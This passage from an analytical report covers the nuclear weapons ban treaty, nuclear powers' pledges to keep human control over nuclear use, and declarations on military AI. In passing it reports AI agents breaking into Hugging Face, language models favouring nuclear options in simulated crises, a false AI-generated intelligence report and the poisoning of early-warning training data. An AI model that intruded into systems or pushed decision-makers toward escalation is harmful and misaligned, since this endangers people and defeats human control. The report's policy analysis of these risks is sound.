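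The review conference failed to agree on a final document. It works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. As NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* explains, supporters of a ban then moved to the UN General Assembly, where a majority decides. A working group voted by 68 to 22 in August 2016 to recommend negotiations. The Assembly approved them in December, and the treaty was ready seven months later.

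| Date | Step | States in support |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Call for a ban at the Vienna conference | 44 |
| May 2015 | Humanitarian Pledge, on the 18th | 86 |
| Final count | Humanitarian Pledge | 127 |
| December 2016 | General Assembly vote to negotiate | 113 |
| July 2017 | Vote to adopt the treaty | 122 |
| October 2020 | Fiftieth ratification, which brought the treaty into force on 22 January 2021 | 50 |
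| June 2022 | Ratifications | 66 |
| November 2026 | Ratifications | 75 |

### Why most endorsers gave up nothing

Nearly all the governments that endorsed the pledge had already renounced nuclear weapons when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many had also joined regional treaties that ban the weapons from Latin America, Africa, the South Pacific, South-East Asia and Central Asia. The pledge set no deadline and did not specify what kind of legal measure should fill the gap, so governments could endorse it whether they wanted a treaty at once or only wanted to complain to the nuclear powers.

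The pledge was difficult for states that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons, because it committed them to help "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" weapons that their own defence plans depended on. These states could deplore nuclear weapons without difficulty, as two other texts from the spring of 2015 show. On 28 April Austria read out a joint statement that nuclear weapons must never be used again "under any circumstances". NTI counts 160 states behind it, including Japan and three NATO members, Denmark, Iceland and Norway. None of these four endorsed the pledge. Two days later Australia spoke for 26 governments, most of them American allies. They said that nuclear war must never occur, but left out "under any circumstances" and warned that there were "no short cuts" to disarmament.

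Joining the treaty commits a state to a little more than endorsing the pledge does. Members may not develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, help others do so, or allow another state to station them on their territory. For a country that has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed protector, most of this repeats existing promises. Such a country must keep its existing inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency but need not accept a stricter one. The main new duties are to help victims of nuclear use and testing and to clean up contaminated land, which matter in places such as Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons. Kazakhstan and Kiribati are trying to set up an international fund for this work, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan reaffirms nuclear disarmament commitment at first TPNW review conference*.

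Members do give up the option of later relying on another state's nuclear weapons for protection. Sweden voted to adopt the treaty in 2017, decided in 2019 not to sign it, and joined NATO in 2024. If it had ratified the treaty in 2017, it would have had to choose between the treaty and NATO's nuclear planning when Russia's invasion of Ukraine made the alliance look indispensable.

### Recruiting states with praise

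In *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, Petrova (2019) argues that governments joined the landmine treaty and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions (bombs that scatter many smaller ones) early because they aspired to lead and because campaigners praised them for it. This is a better explanation of how such campaigns start than the usual one, in which campaigners shame governments that lag behind. Shame was of little use in recruiting states that had no nuclear weapons. Petrova also argues that a norm can take off because great powers oppose it. A small state presumably gets more credit for leading when the United States and Russia are opposed.

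The pledge fits Petrova's account well, although her cases do not include nuclear weapons. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa took the lead in the General Assembly, and none of them would normally have much say over nuclear weapons. Campaigners treated each endorsement as an achievement. Fihn, then head of ICAN, called the pledge "historic" and said it showed that governments were ready to act without the nuclear powers. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017, which brought the treaty's supporters more praise.

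Opposition from the great powers also raised the treaty's profile. In October 2016 the United States sent its NATO allies a paper urging them to vote against negotiations rather than abstain. The paper warned that a ban could affect countries that stayed outside it and weaken alliances. American officials would have had little reason to lobby so hard if they had thought the treaty would be purely symbolic.

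ICAN says that the pledge was "instrumental" in building support for negotiations. ICAN helped run the campaign, so it is not a neutral judge, and 44 states had wanted a ban before the pledge existed. But those 44 could not have won a vote in the General Assembly. As the list of endorsers grew, each government could see that a majority was within reach and that the nuclear powers could not block it there. The list worked much like the common understanding that influenced Andreoni's groups in the laboratory. This is the best evidence so far that a promise that requires little of those who make it can help produce a binding text, though the governments concerned already wanted roughly the same thing.

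### A cascade that slowed after one third

Finnemore and Sikkink expect adoption to speed up once about a third of states have joined. The pledge spread this way, but ratification of the treaty slowed at about that point. The treaty's monitors count 197 states, so a third is about 66, and the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban States Solidify 2017 Treaty* reports 66 ratifications at the time of the members' first meeting in June 2022. Until then, about 14 states a year had ratified the treaty, and about two a year have done so since.

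In September 2025 Ghana ratified the treaty and Kyrgyzstan signed it, bringing the total to 74 members and 25 further signatories. Beyond Nuclear celebrated this as a global majority in *Majority of the world now signed on to TPNW*. By the end of November 2026 there were 75 members and 26 other signatories (allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026)). The majority depends on counting states that have signed but not ratified, because only 38 per cent of states are bound by the treaty's full terms.

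Praise may help to explain the slowdown, because the tenth government to ratify can claim to be a leader in a way the seventy-sixth can't. A campaign that relies on praising leaders should therefore start fast and then slow down. A simpler explanation is that few willing states remain outside the treaty. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) counts 44 opponents, three quarters of them in Europe. It also counts 42 states that have nuclear weapons or rely on an ally's, none of which has joined. Kazakhstan and the Philippines, which have defence treaties with Russia and the United States respectively, have joined, but neither claims the protection of its ally's nuclear weapons.

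The largest military powers also stayed out of the landmine treaty, but some producers and users of mines joined it. No member of the nuclear ban has warheads to destroy. South Africa is the closest to an exception because it once built nuclear weapons, but it dismantled them more than 25 years before the treaty.

### Does the treaty affect anyone outside it?

Sceptics conclude that the treaty binds only countries that were already abstaining from nuclear weapons. Its supporters reply that it was meant to work by making the weapons disreputable, without needing the nuclear powers to sign at the start. They expect banks to stop financing the companies that build the weapons, voters in allied countries to object to hosting them, and possession to become gradually harder to defend. This theory is reasonable and can be checked against events since 2017.

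Some investors have decided to sell their shares in companies involved in making nuclear weapons, including ABP, a large Dutch pension fund, which announced its decision in January 2018. But Norway's state oil fund had excluded several such companies in 2006, eleven years before the treaty existed, so not every sale resulted from the treaty. Most of the companies are large arms and aerospace firms that work for governments under long contracts. If one fund sells their shares, another can buy them, and the contracts continue.

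General Assembly support for a resolution on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons has changed little since 2015, when 144 states voted for it. Austria has sponsored the resolution every year since, and it received 136 votes in the 2023 session, according to a record kept by the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent. Such votes are also a poor measure of conviction. In October 2016 North Korea, which had tested two nuclear devices that year, voted to negotiate a ban but did not attend the talks.

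The treaty's influence on what governments say is a little more promising. In June 2022, the ban treaty's members condemned all nuclear threats. That November, after months of Russian hints about nuclear use, the G20 governments declared in similar terms that "the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible". Six of them have nuclear weapons, including Russia. But the G20 might have said this in response to the Russian threats even without the treaty, and two years later Russia widened the circumstances in which it says it might use nuclear weapons.

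Allied governments at first seemed to feel some pressure. The Dutch parliament pushed its government to attend the treaty negotiations, where the Netherlands cast the only vote against the treaty. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* records that Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway sent observers to the first meeting of members in 2022 despite strong American objections. But Germany and Norway stayed away in 2025, and the monitor now reports that more allies are taking part in exercises for nuclear strikes. Hundreds of town councils, many in NATO countries, have endorsed the ban through an appeal that ICAN runs, but this is another pledge that requires little of those who make it.

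### How firm is public support?

Public opinion in democracies is central to the supporters' theory. In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) tested how well public support for the treaty holds up when a government argues against it. They surveyed 1,219 Americans, showing some of them one of four messages against the treaty and a control group none. Three messages gave the US government's reasons: that the country needs nuclear weapons to protect itself from other nuclear powers, that the ban undermines the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or that it is weakly verified and enforced. The fourth described opposition from a group of people rather than officials.

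In the control group, 58 per cent of men and 72 per cent of women wanted the United States to join the treaty. The argument about weak enforcement reduced support by 19 percentage points, the argument about security by 17, and the group's opposition by 10. The claim about the Non-Proliferation Treaty reduced it by 8 points, with a standard error of 4.4, so that result could be due to chance.

These figures come from a replication, *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)* (Daarstad, Park and Balogh 2023), which found no coding errors that affected the results. It also found that the security argument lowered support for the treaty by 28 points among women but only 7 or 8 among men. The original study did not examine differences between men and women, so this result needs to be tested on new data.

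These results are a problem for the treaty's supporters. Most Americans in the study liked the ban until they heard a sentence or two against it, and a government that opposes the treaty can make those arguments whenever the subject comes up. But none of the messages changed respondents' wider views about nuclear weapons, so the doubts they raised seem to have been about this particular treaty. The study covered only American opinion and only messages against the treaty, so it cannot show what a sustained campaign for the treaty might achieve in Germany or Japan.

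### The first review conference

The treaty's members opened their first review conference in New York on 30 November 2026, with South Africa presiding. They hoped to agree on a five-year plan covering verification, help for victims and recruiting new members. The conference was due to close on 4 December, and its outcome was still undecided on the 3rd. In Seoul, survivors of the atomic bombings and other campaigners set out empty chairs to protest that South Korea, Japan and the nuclear powers had stayed away (Head Topics' *원폭피해자 등 시민단체, '빈 의자'로 TPNW 평가회의 불참 규탄*).

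Members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons should find it easier to agree than members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did in May, because the governments most likely to object are absent. For the same reason, an agreed plan would be little evidence of whether the nuclear powers are any closer to disarming.

### Answers to the five questions

1. *What did governments promise, and at what cost?* Endorsers of the pledge promised to cooperate towards an unspecified legal measure, which cost most of them nothing. The treaty is binding but requires little new conduct from a typical member. Its real price is the loss of a future option, and Sweden declined to pay it.

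2. *Who joined, in what order, and were critical states among them?* Governments without nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed protectors joined first, and so far they are the only ones to have joined. The treaty reached a third of the world's states in 2022 without a single critical state, and then slowed down.

3. *Did a forum or monitor keep the promise alive?* Yes. Three conferences in under two years gave the pledge an audience, and the General Assembly gave its supporters a place where nobody had a veto. ICAN and the Ban Monitor keep watch on governments, but the treaty still lacks an authority that could verify the dismantling of an arsenal.

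4. *Did later steps become costlier and more binding?* They became binding remarkably fast. It took just over six years to get from one country's pledge to a treaty in force, against 98 for chemical weapons. The difference is that the chemical treaty made its members destroy their arsenals, while the nuclear ban has yet to make anyone give up a warhead.

5. *Did conduct change, compared with what would have happened anyway?* Among members, hardly at all, since they were not going to build nuclear weapons. Among the nuclear powers, there is no sign of it. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said as the review conference opened that arsenals "continue to be improved and, in some cases, expanded" (Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026)). Some investors and town councils did act, but most of the pressure on allied governments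 that the treaty's supporters hoped for has yet to appear.

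## The promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control

None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but seven have said that people rather than machines will decide whether to use them. The promise requires very little of these states, because none claims to want a computer that can start a nuclear war. It would require more if it also covered the work computers do before a leader decides.

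Officials describe this principle as keeping a "human in the loop". According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the US Defense Department's 2012 definition requires a person to select a specific target and authorise the attack. If a person is only "on the loop", the weapon can choose its own target and attack without permission, but the person can stop it. The definition concerns weapons in general, and governments have not agreed on what it means for nuclear operations.

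### How the promise spread

In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body Congress created, recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Britain promised in June 2022 to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it used AI, and encouraged other nuclear powers to do the same. Two months later it made a joint promise with the United States and France.

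| Date | Who promised | Wording | What people would control |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France, in a joint paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review conference | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | The information behind a decision, and its execution |
| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, after meeting in Peru | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision to use the weapons |
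| After December 2024 | Pakistan, in a reply to a UN resolution | Support for "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision to use the weapons |
| February 2026 | India, in a speech to the Conference on Disarmament | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions, without saying which |
| May 2026 | United States, in its report to the NPT review conference | "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" | The information behind a decision, and its execution |
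| May 2026 | Russia, in its report to the same conference | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Not specified |

The Russian wording comes from an unofficial machine translation, so little should hang on a phrase such as "decisive role".

The Arms Control Association lists no such promise by Israel or North Korea. Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise to keep them under human control. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces gives the country's leader sole command, but also requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. This may refer to standing orders to officers rather than a machine, but it is still the closest any nuclear-armed government has come to publicly endorsing automated launch.

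### Did wider agreement require thinner words?

An imagined attack shows the difference between the first two rows of the table. Satellites report missile launches. Software judges the report to be genuine, works out where the missiles will land, and offers the president three ways to respond. The president picks one, and software passes the order to the missile crews. This would satisfy Biden and Xi's promise, because a person made the decision. Under the 2022 paper, people would also have to take part in judging the report, preparing the options and passing on the order, if these count as "critical" actions. But the three governments did not say which actions are critical, and an officer who glances at a screen and presses a button is arguably "involved".

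A Cold War incident shows why the earlier steps matter. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the system. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably triggered the report. Petrov's job was only to inform the people who could order a launch, so a government could replace an officer in his role with software without breaking the 2024 promise.

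The joint texts did cover less as more governments joined. In 2023 the United States put the sentence from the 2022 paper into its draft of a declaration on military AI for a much larger group of states. Kimball (2026) points out in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that the published version no longer mentioned nuclear weapons. With China, the Biden administration settled for a statement covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and even that came after "months of reported resistance", according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024). This is roughly what Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk would predict, because an honest message between two parties has to be vaguer when their interests are further apart.

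The pattern has exceptions. Pakistan accepted the full 2022 wording when it endorsed the outcome of a military AI summit in Seoul in 2024. The United States kept the word "informing" in its own policy after agreeing to a text with China that lacked it, and again after Donald Trump replaced Biden, so accepting the narrower text did not weaken its own policy. Nobody outside China knows whether the Chinese government would accept the full wording. In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, it said that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control, which covers more weapons than the 2024 statement but leaves out the information on which people act.

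The governments do not agree on wording either. Pakistan used the phrase "meaningful human control" to describe the principle it supports. Russia, in a comment to the United Nations, opposed using that phrase in international agreements because international law does not define it.

### Why the promise costs so little

The United States, Britain and France described their 2022 promise as "consistent with long-standing policy". That was probably true of the others too. A leader who let a machine launch nuclear weapons would risk national destruction from a software fault and give up personal power over the country's most important weapons.

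Even the most automated nuclear launch system known from the Cold War kept people in it. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, to retaliate if a surprise attack killed the Soviet leaders. If the system had been switched on in a crisis, lost contact with the leadership and detected nuclear explosions, it would have passed launch authority to officers in a bunker, who would still have had to act for a launch to happen.

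There is some reason to believe a promise of human control even though nobody can verify it. A government might automate retaliation to convince an enemy that killing its leaders would achieve nothing. This deters the enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so such a government would gain nothing by claiming to rely on people. The same reasoning does not apply to a no-first-use pledge. But governments do not always disclose automated systems. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret for years, and a government that used AI to find an enemy's submarines would have a strong reason to hide it.

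The promise also rules out few options that states now expect to want, but that could change. If missiles became so fast that leaders had only a minute or two to respond, or if a government feared that a first strike would kill everyone with authority to retaliate, automation would look more attractive. The risk of being caught breaking the promise is close to zero, because the relevant software is among a state's best-kept secrets.

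The promise required little of China, but China was still reluctant to make it in 2024, probably for diplomatic reasons. It had suspended arms control talks with the United States that July over American arms sales to Taiwan, and it has long resisted negotiations that might lead to limits on its much smaller arsenal. Its reluctance is therefore weak evidence that it wanted to automate any control of its nuclear weapons.

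### What happens before the decision

Militaries are already using AI in the work that comes before a nuclear decision. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data. His statement, which Kimball quotes, is consistent with every promise in the table, including the one the United States made two months later.

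One use of AI is early warning, but such a system has to learn from examples, and no country has ever detected a real large-scale nuclear attack. RSIS, a research institute in Singapore, notes that the shortage of training data and benchmarks makes it hard to know how accurate the system would be, and that good performance in simulations may not carry over to real operations. An enemy could also tamper with the training data so that the system missed certain threats, possibly without anyone noticing until a crisis.

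Interpreting a warning of attack depends heavily on human judgement. Suppose a system never misses an attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. In quiet times, when the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, a million days would bring about 100 false alarms and one real attack, so an alarm would be genuine about 1 per cent of the time. In a severe crisis, when the daily chance might be one in a thousand, a million days would bring 1,000 attacks and about 100 false alarms, so an alarm would be genuine about 91 per cent of the time. The leader has to know which situation applies. If AI also wrote the intelligence reports on how dangerous the situation is, the leader's two sources might share the same error, and the leader would have lost the independent check that Petrov supplied.

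Such errors may already have occurred. War on the Rocks reports that in the spring of 2026, while American forces were operating against Iran, the United States and China nearly went to war over a false AI-generated intelligence report. It also cites research in which some language models, including China's DeepSeek, leaned towards nuclear options in simulated crises. A leader who chooses from options drawn up by such a model makes the final decision but perhaps doesn't control which options are considered.

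People also tend to trust a computer's advice over their own judgement, especially under stress. This tendency, known as automation bias, gets worse when they have to decide quickly. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told the US government broadcaster VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He fears that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on AI's recommendations.

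The promise does not cover AI's effect on the other side's fears. Kimball warns that if AI could continuously track an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, the enemy could no longer be sure that enough of them would survive a first strike. It might build more weapons, or use its existing ones before it lost them. Such an arms race could happen even if both governments kept a person in charge of every launch.

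### Has the promise grown more demanding?

The United States has put part of the promise into law. Section 1638 of its defence act for the 2025 fiscal year makes it national policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in executing the president's nuclear decisions. A law is harder to change than a speech, but this one commits the country to less than the 2022 paper did, because the quoted principle covers carrying out a decision and not the information behind it. The wording "should not" in a statement of policy is also weaker than a prohibition.

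Since 2024, the promise between the United States and China has broadened in scope but has not become more binding. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026. Xi visited the White House later that month, and the two governments then published separate accounts, which War on the Rocks quotes. China affirmed in its account that "AI must be kept under human control". The United States used its account to announce a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI) and a channel through which the two sides could tell each other about incidents.

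Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it mentions no agreement on military decisions. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced such an agreement on television the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

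Bessent's first version covers every military decision, while his second covers only large operations. Read literally, the first says that the machine makes the decision while a person is "involved", which is weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi affirmed. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks recorded the agreement, so China can say it agreed to something else, or to nothing. Both armies are developing autonomous drones, so a promise about all military operations would go much further than the one about nuclear weapons, and that may be why no statement included it.

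The two leaders also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, and the three issued a joint declaration. In it they repeated the 1985 statement that nuclear war must never be fought and promised talks on nuclear risks without setting a date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The other points that Croucher highlights in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) concern UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of officials from international courts. The three governments had each affirmed human control before, but they seem not to have used this opportunity to do so together.

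### The dialogue that was due in November

The White House said in September that the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but it is not clear that it did. In the second week of November, Bessent said that the government had established the dialogue and expected it to cover testing new models and "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (Sputnik 2026, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*). The accounts of Shenzhen by Xinhua, VOA and The Straits Times mention no session of it, though the leaders' own conversation about AI may have been the promised exchange. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported on the day of the summit that the details of the incident channel were still to be settled.

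The channel may matter more than the words about human control, because others can see whether a government uses it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent, a program that acts on its own over many steps, breaking into computer systems in the other country. This was already a practical concern, since nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Triolo said each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, thinks anything affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

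If the United States warned China about a runaway agent that China had not yet found, it would sacrifice some pride but show China something about its intentions. The warning would be the kind of small test needed in Watson's model of gradual trust. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow is a modest precedent. It led to permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk in both capitals in 1987, and in 2013 the two governments extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. But this growth took fifty years and did little to limit what either side built.

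Neither government seems eager for more. Trump said at the November summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, suggested after the September meeting that its limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

### Why nuclear-armed states would not vote for it

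In 2025 the UN General Assembly gave the nuclear powers a chance to endorse the principle together, but none did. The Assembly demanded that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, people keep control and oversight of the weapons' command, control and communications systems. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025) also urged the nuclear powers to publish policies stating that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", though they could withhold details to protect national security.

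The disarmament committee approved the text on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

| Vote on 1 December 2025 | Nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|
| For | None |
| Against | Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
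| Abstained | China, India, Pakistan |

The other three votes against came from Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, on the list published by the United Nations.

The sponsors tried to use the earlier promises as leverage, which is the first stage of entrapment. In the preamble, they noted what China and the United States had affirmed in 2024 and the similar policy of Britain and France, and urged other governments to make such declarations. Of the four governments cited, three voted no and one abstained.

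RSIS summarises their reasons. Russia thought the Assembly should not take up the matter until the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. The three Western governments objected that the text ignored the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command, and China gave a similar reason. Pakistan complained that the resolution overlooked other risks from AI, as well as differences in how nuclear-armed states run their systems and what they disclose about them.

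The Western objection is the most revealing, because a government that had promised only to let a person take the final decision would have lost nothing by voting for human oversight of the whole system, unless it expected someone to ask what AI was doing in the rest of that system. The Assembly's demand would give 118 governments a basis for asking. RSIS similarly concludes that the nuclear powers were guarding against expectations that even a non-binding text can create. On this view, the vote is better evidence of how far the individual promises reach than the promises themselves.

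That reading may be too simple. The resolution opens by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and nuclear-armed states often oppose disarmament texts written by countries without such weapons, whatever else the texts contain. The United States also objected to a second, broader resolution on military AI, saying it risked leading to a "global governance regime" for the technology. The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024, so some of the opposition reflects the change of president.

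The Assembly put the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session, so the sponsors can press it again. The NPT review conference of May 2026 was another opportunity, but it did not address AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). The United States and Russia made their promises to that conference only in their national reports, which did not need other states' agreement.

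### A first step, or an inert one

The Arms Control Association calls the promises "meaningful first steps", and the case for them rests mostly on their future effects. Governments have promised not to automate the launch decision while none of them much wants to. If shorter warning times later make automation tempting, officials who oppose it will be able to cite their own government's promise and, in the United States, a law. Price made this argument about the 1899 declaration on gas. But an early promise can also disappear once the weapon becomes useful, as the balloon declaration of the same year did.

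The American promise has at least survived a change of president. Trump's administration abandoned many of Biden's policies on AI, but in May 2026 it told the review conference that it would keep a person in the loop "in all cases". Patell and Guest's type shift problem, that rivals can learn little about the next government from an honest promise, has not yet arisen here. However, the policy is older than Biden's administration and suits any president who wants to keep personal control.

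The opposing case is that the promise lacks depth, in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, because it describes what governments would have done anyway. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026), who heads the Arms Control Association, calls the principle "necessary" but insufficient, because there are no agreed definitions or accountability mechanisms and the nuclear powers have held no sustained talks on how to put it into practice. One could also argue that the promise does harm, because a government can reassure its public that a human will always decide while letting software determine most of what that human knows. The easy promise would then make a more demanding one less likely.

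There is little evidence so far that the promise has done harm or good. Nobody has shown that making it led a government to slow its work on stricter rules. Only the 2022 version has real potential, because its word "informing" could cover early warning, intelligence and the list of options, where AI is spreading. If China and Russia accepted that word and all the governments defined it, the promise would begin to constrain them.

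### What would make the promise checkable

Most proposals concern procedures and the layout of equipment, because nobody expects a nuclear power to open its command software to foreign inspectors, and an inspector who saw the code could not be sure that it would stay the same the following week. Several proposals came out of a meeting in Rome in July 2026, where more than 200 participants, including Nobel laureates, called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) supports considering a treaty but suggests that voluntary steps could come first.

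It also offers a minimum definition of human control. Decision-makers must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. This is much more useful than "in the loop" because one could test it in an exercise by feeding officers a false warning and seeing whether they question it.

| Proposal | What it would require | What outsiders could check |
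|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine (UN General Assembly) | A national policy that rules out autonomous decisions on nuclear use | Whether the policy exists and how precise it is |
| Firebreaks (Kimball) | Physical separation between AI warning systems and launch controls | Very little without access to secret equipment |
| Limits on targeting (Kimball) | No AI in choosing nuclear targets, before or during a war | Almost nothing |
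| Fail-safe reviews (European Leadership Network) | Repeated national tests of whether AI could corrupt data or defeat safeguards | That a review took place, and any summary the government releases |
| Reports and audits (Kimball) | Regular military reports on the use of AI, with independent audits | Whether the reports are consistent, and how governments answer questions |
| More time to decide (European Leadership Network) | Fewer weapons ready for immediate launch | Some changes to forces, such as warheads stored apart from missiles |

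The measures that deal most directly with AI are the hardest to check. The last measure, which gives leaders hours to decide, is the easiest to observe. It would help even if a government had lied about its software, because a leader could wait for a second source of information. But it also requires the greatest sacrifice. The United States and Russia keep some missiles ready to launch within minutes because each fears losing them to a first strike, and neither has been willing to give up that readiness in exchange for safer computer systems.

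### Answers to the five questions

1. *What did governments promise, and at what cost?* Seven governments said that people would decide on nuclear use, and some of them added that people would take part in informing and executing the decision. They changed nothing they were doing. The option they gave up has little value now but could gain some if warning times shrink, and since nobody can see a breach, the cost of being caught is close to zero. There was nothing to ratify.

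2. *Who joined, in what order, and were critical states among them?* Three allies went first, followed by Pakistan and then China in 2024, and by India and Russia in 2026. Unlike the nuclear ban, this promise has reached the critical states, apart from Israel and North Korea. There are only nine possible adopters, most of which already agreed, so there was no tipping point to observe.

3. *Did a forum or monitor keep the promise alive?* Barely. The General Assembly tried to become one, and every nuclear-armed state voted against its text or abstained. The US-China dialogue exists on paper, and it is uncertain whether it has met.

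4. *Did later steps become costlier and more binding?* The American law is more binding than anything before it but covers less than the 2022 paper. The understanding at Shenzhen would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but it rests on one official's television interview. Neither amounts to a ratchet.

5. *Did conduct change, compared with what would have happened anyway?* There is no sign of it. No government is known to have dropped a plan for automated launch because of the promise, and the American command that would carry out a nuclear order describes AI as integral to its work.

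## International declarations on military and civilian AI

Any government can endorse a declaration on AI, whereas only the nine with nuclear weapons can promise to keep those weapons under human control. Since 2023 governments have issued two series of legally non-binding declarations, one on military AI and one on civilian AI. The military series drew fewer signatures in February 2026, when the United States declined to sign for the first time. China had already declined in September 2024. The civilian series reached its highest number of signatures in February 2026, after its focus had shifted from the dangers of AI to its benefits.

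### Three summits on military AI

In 2021 the Dutch parliament called on its government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, according to Dutch News' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). The military series of declarations grew out of that request, though they are weaker than a treaty. In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted a summit in The Hague on "responsible AI in the military domain" (REAIM), where governments agreed on a Call to Action promising "appropriate safeguards and human oversight of the use of AI systems". The Government of the Netherlands (2023) also announced a global commission to work out what counts as military AI and how armies could use it responsibly.

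China endorsed the text from the 2023 Hague summit but not the one from the 2024 Seoul summit. At the time of the Hague summit, South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* named China among more than 60 signatories. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the hosts had not invited. In Seoul in September 2024, China sent a delegation and joined the ministers' discussion but did not support the resulting Blueprint for Action, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, incorrectly states that China stayed out of both texts.

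| Text | Date | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | 57 to just over 60, depending on the count | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, led by the United States | November 2023 | 32 at first, 54 by March 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 on the day, 45 later | No | No |

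In Seoul, 61 of the 96 governments present (64 per cent) endorsed the text. The attendance figure comes from Lee's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military*. In A Coruña, Spain, 35 of 85 did so (41 per cent). But governments could join afterwards, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. The number of endorsements therefore fell by about a quarter after Seoul, much less than news reports at the time suggested. About two thirds of the 45 are European. The most serious loss was of critical states, since the two largest military powers both signed in 2023 and neither did in 2026.

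### The American declaration and its present standing

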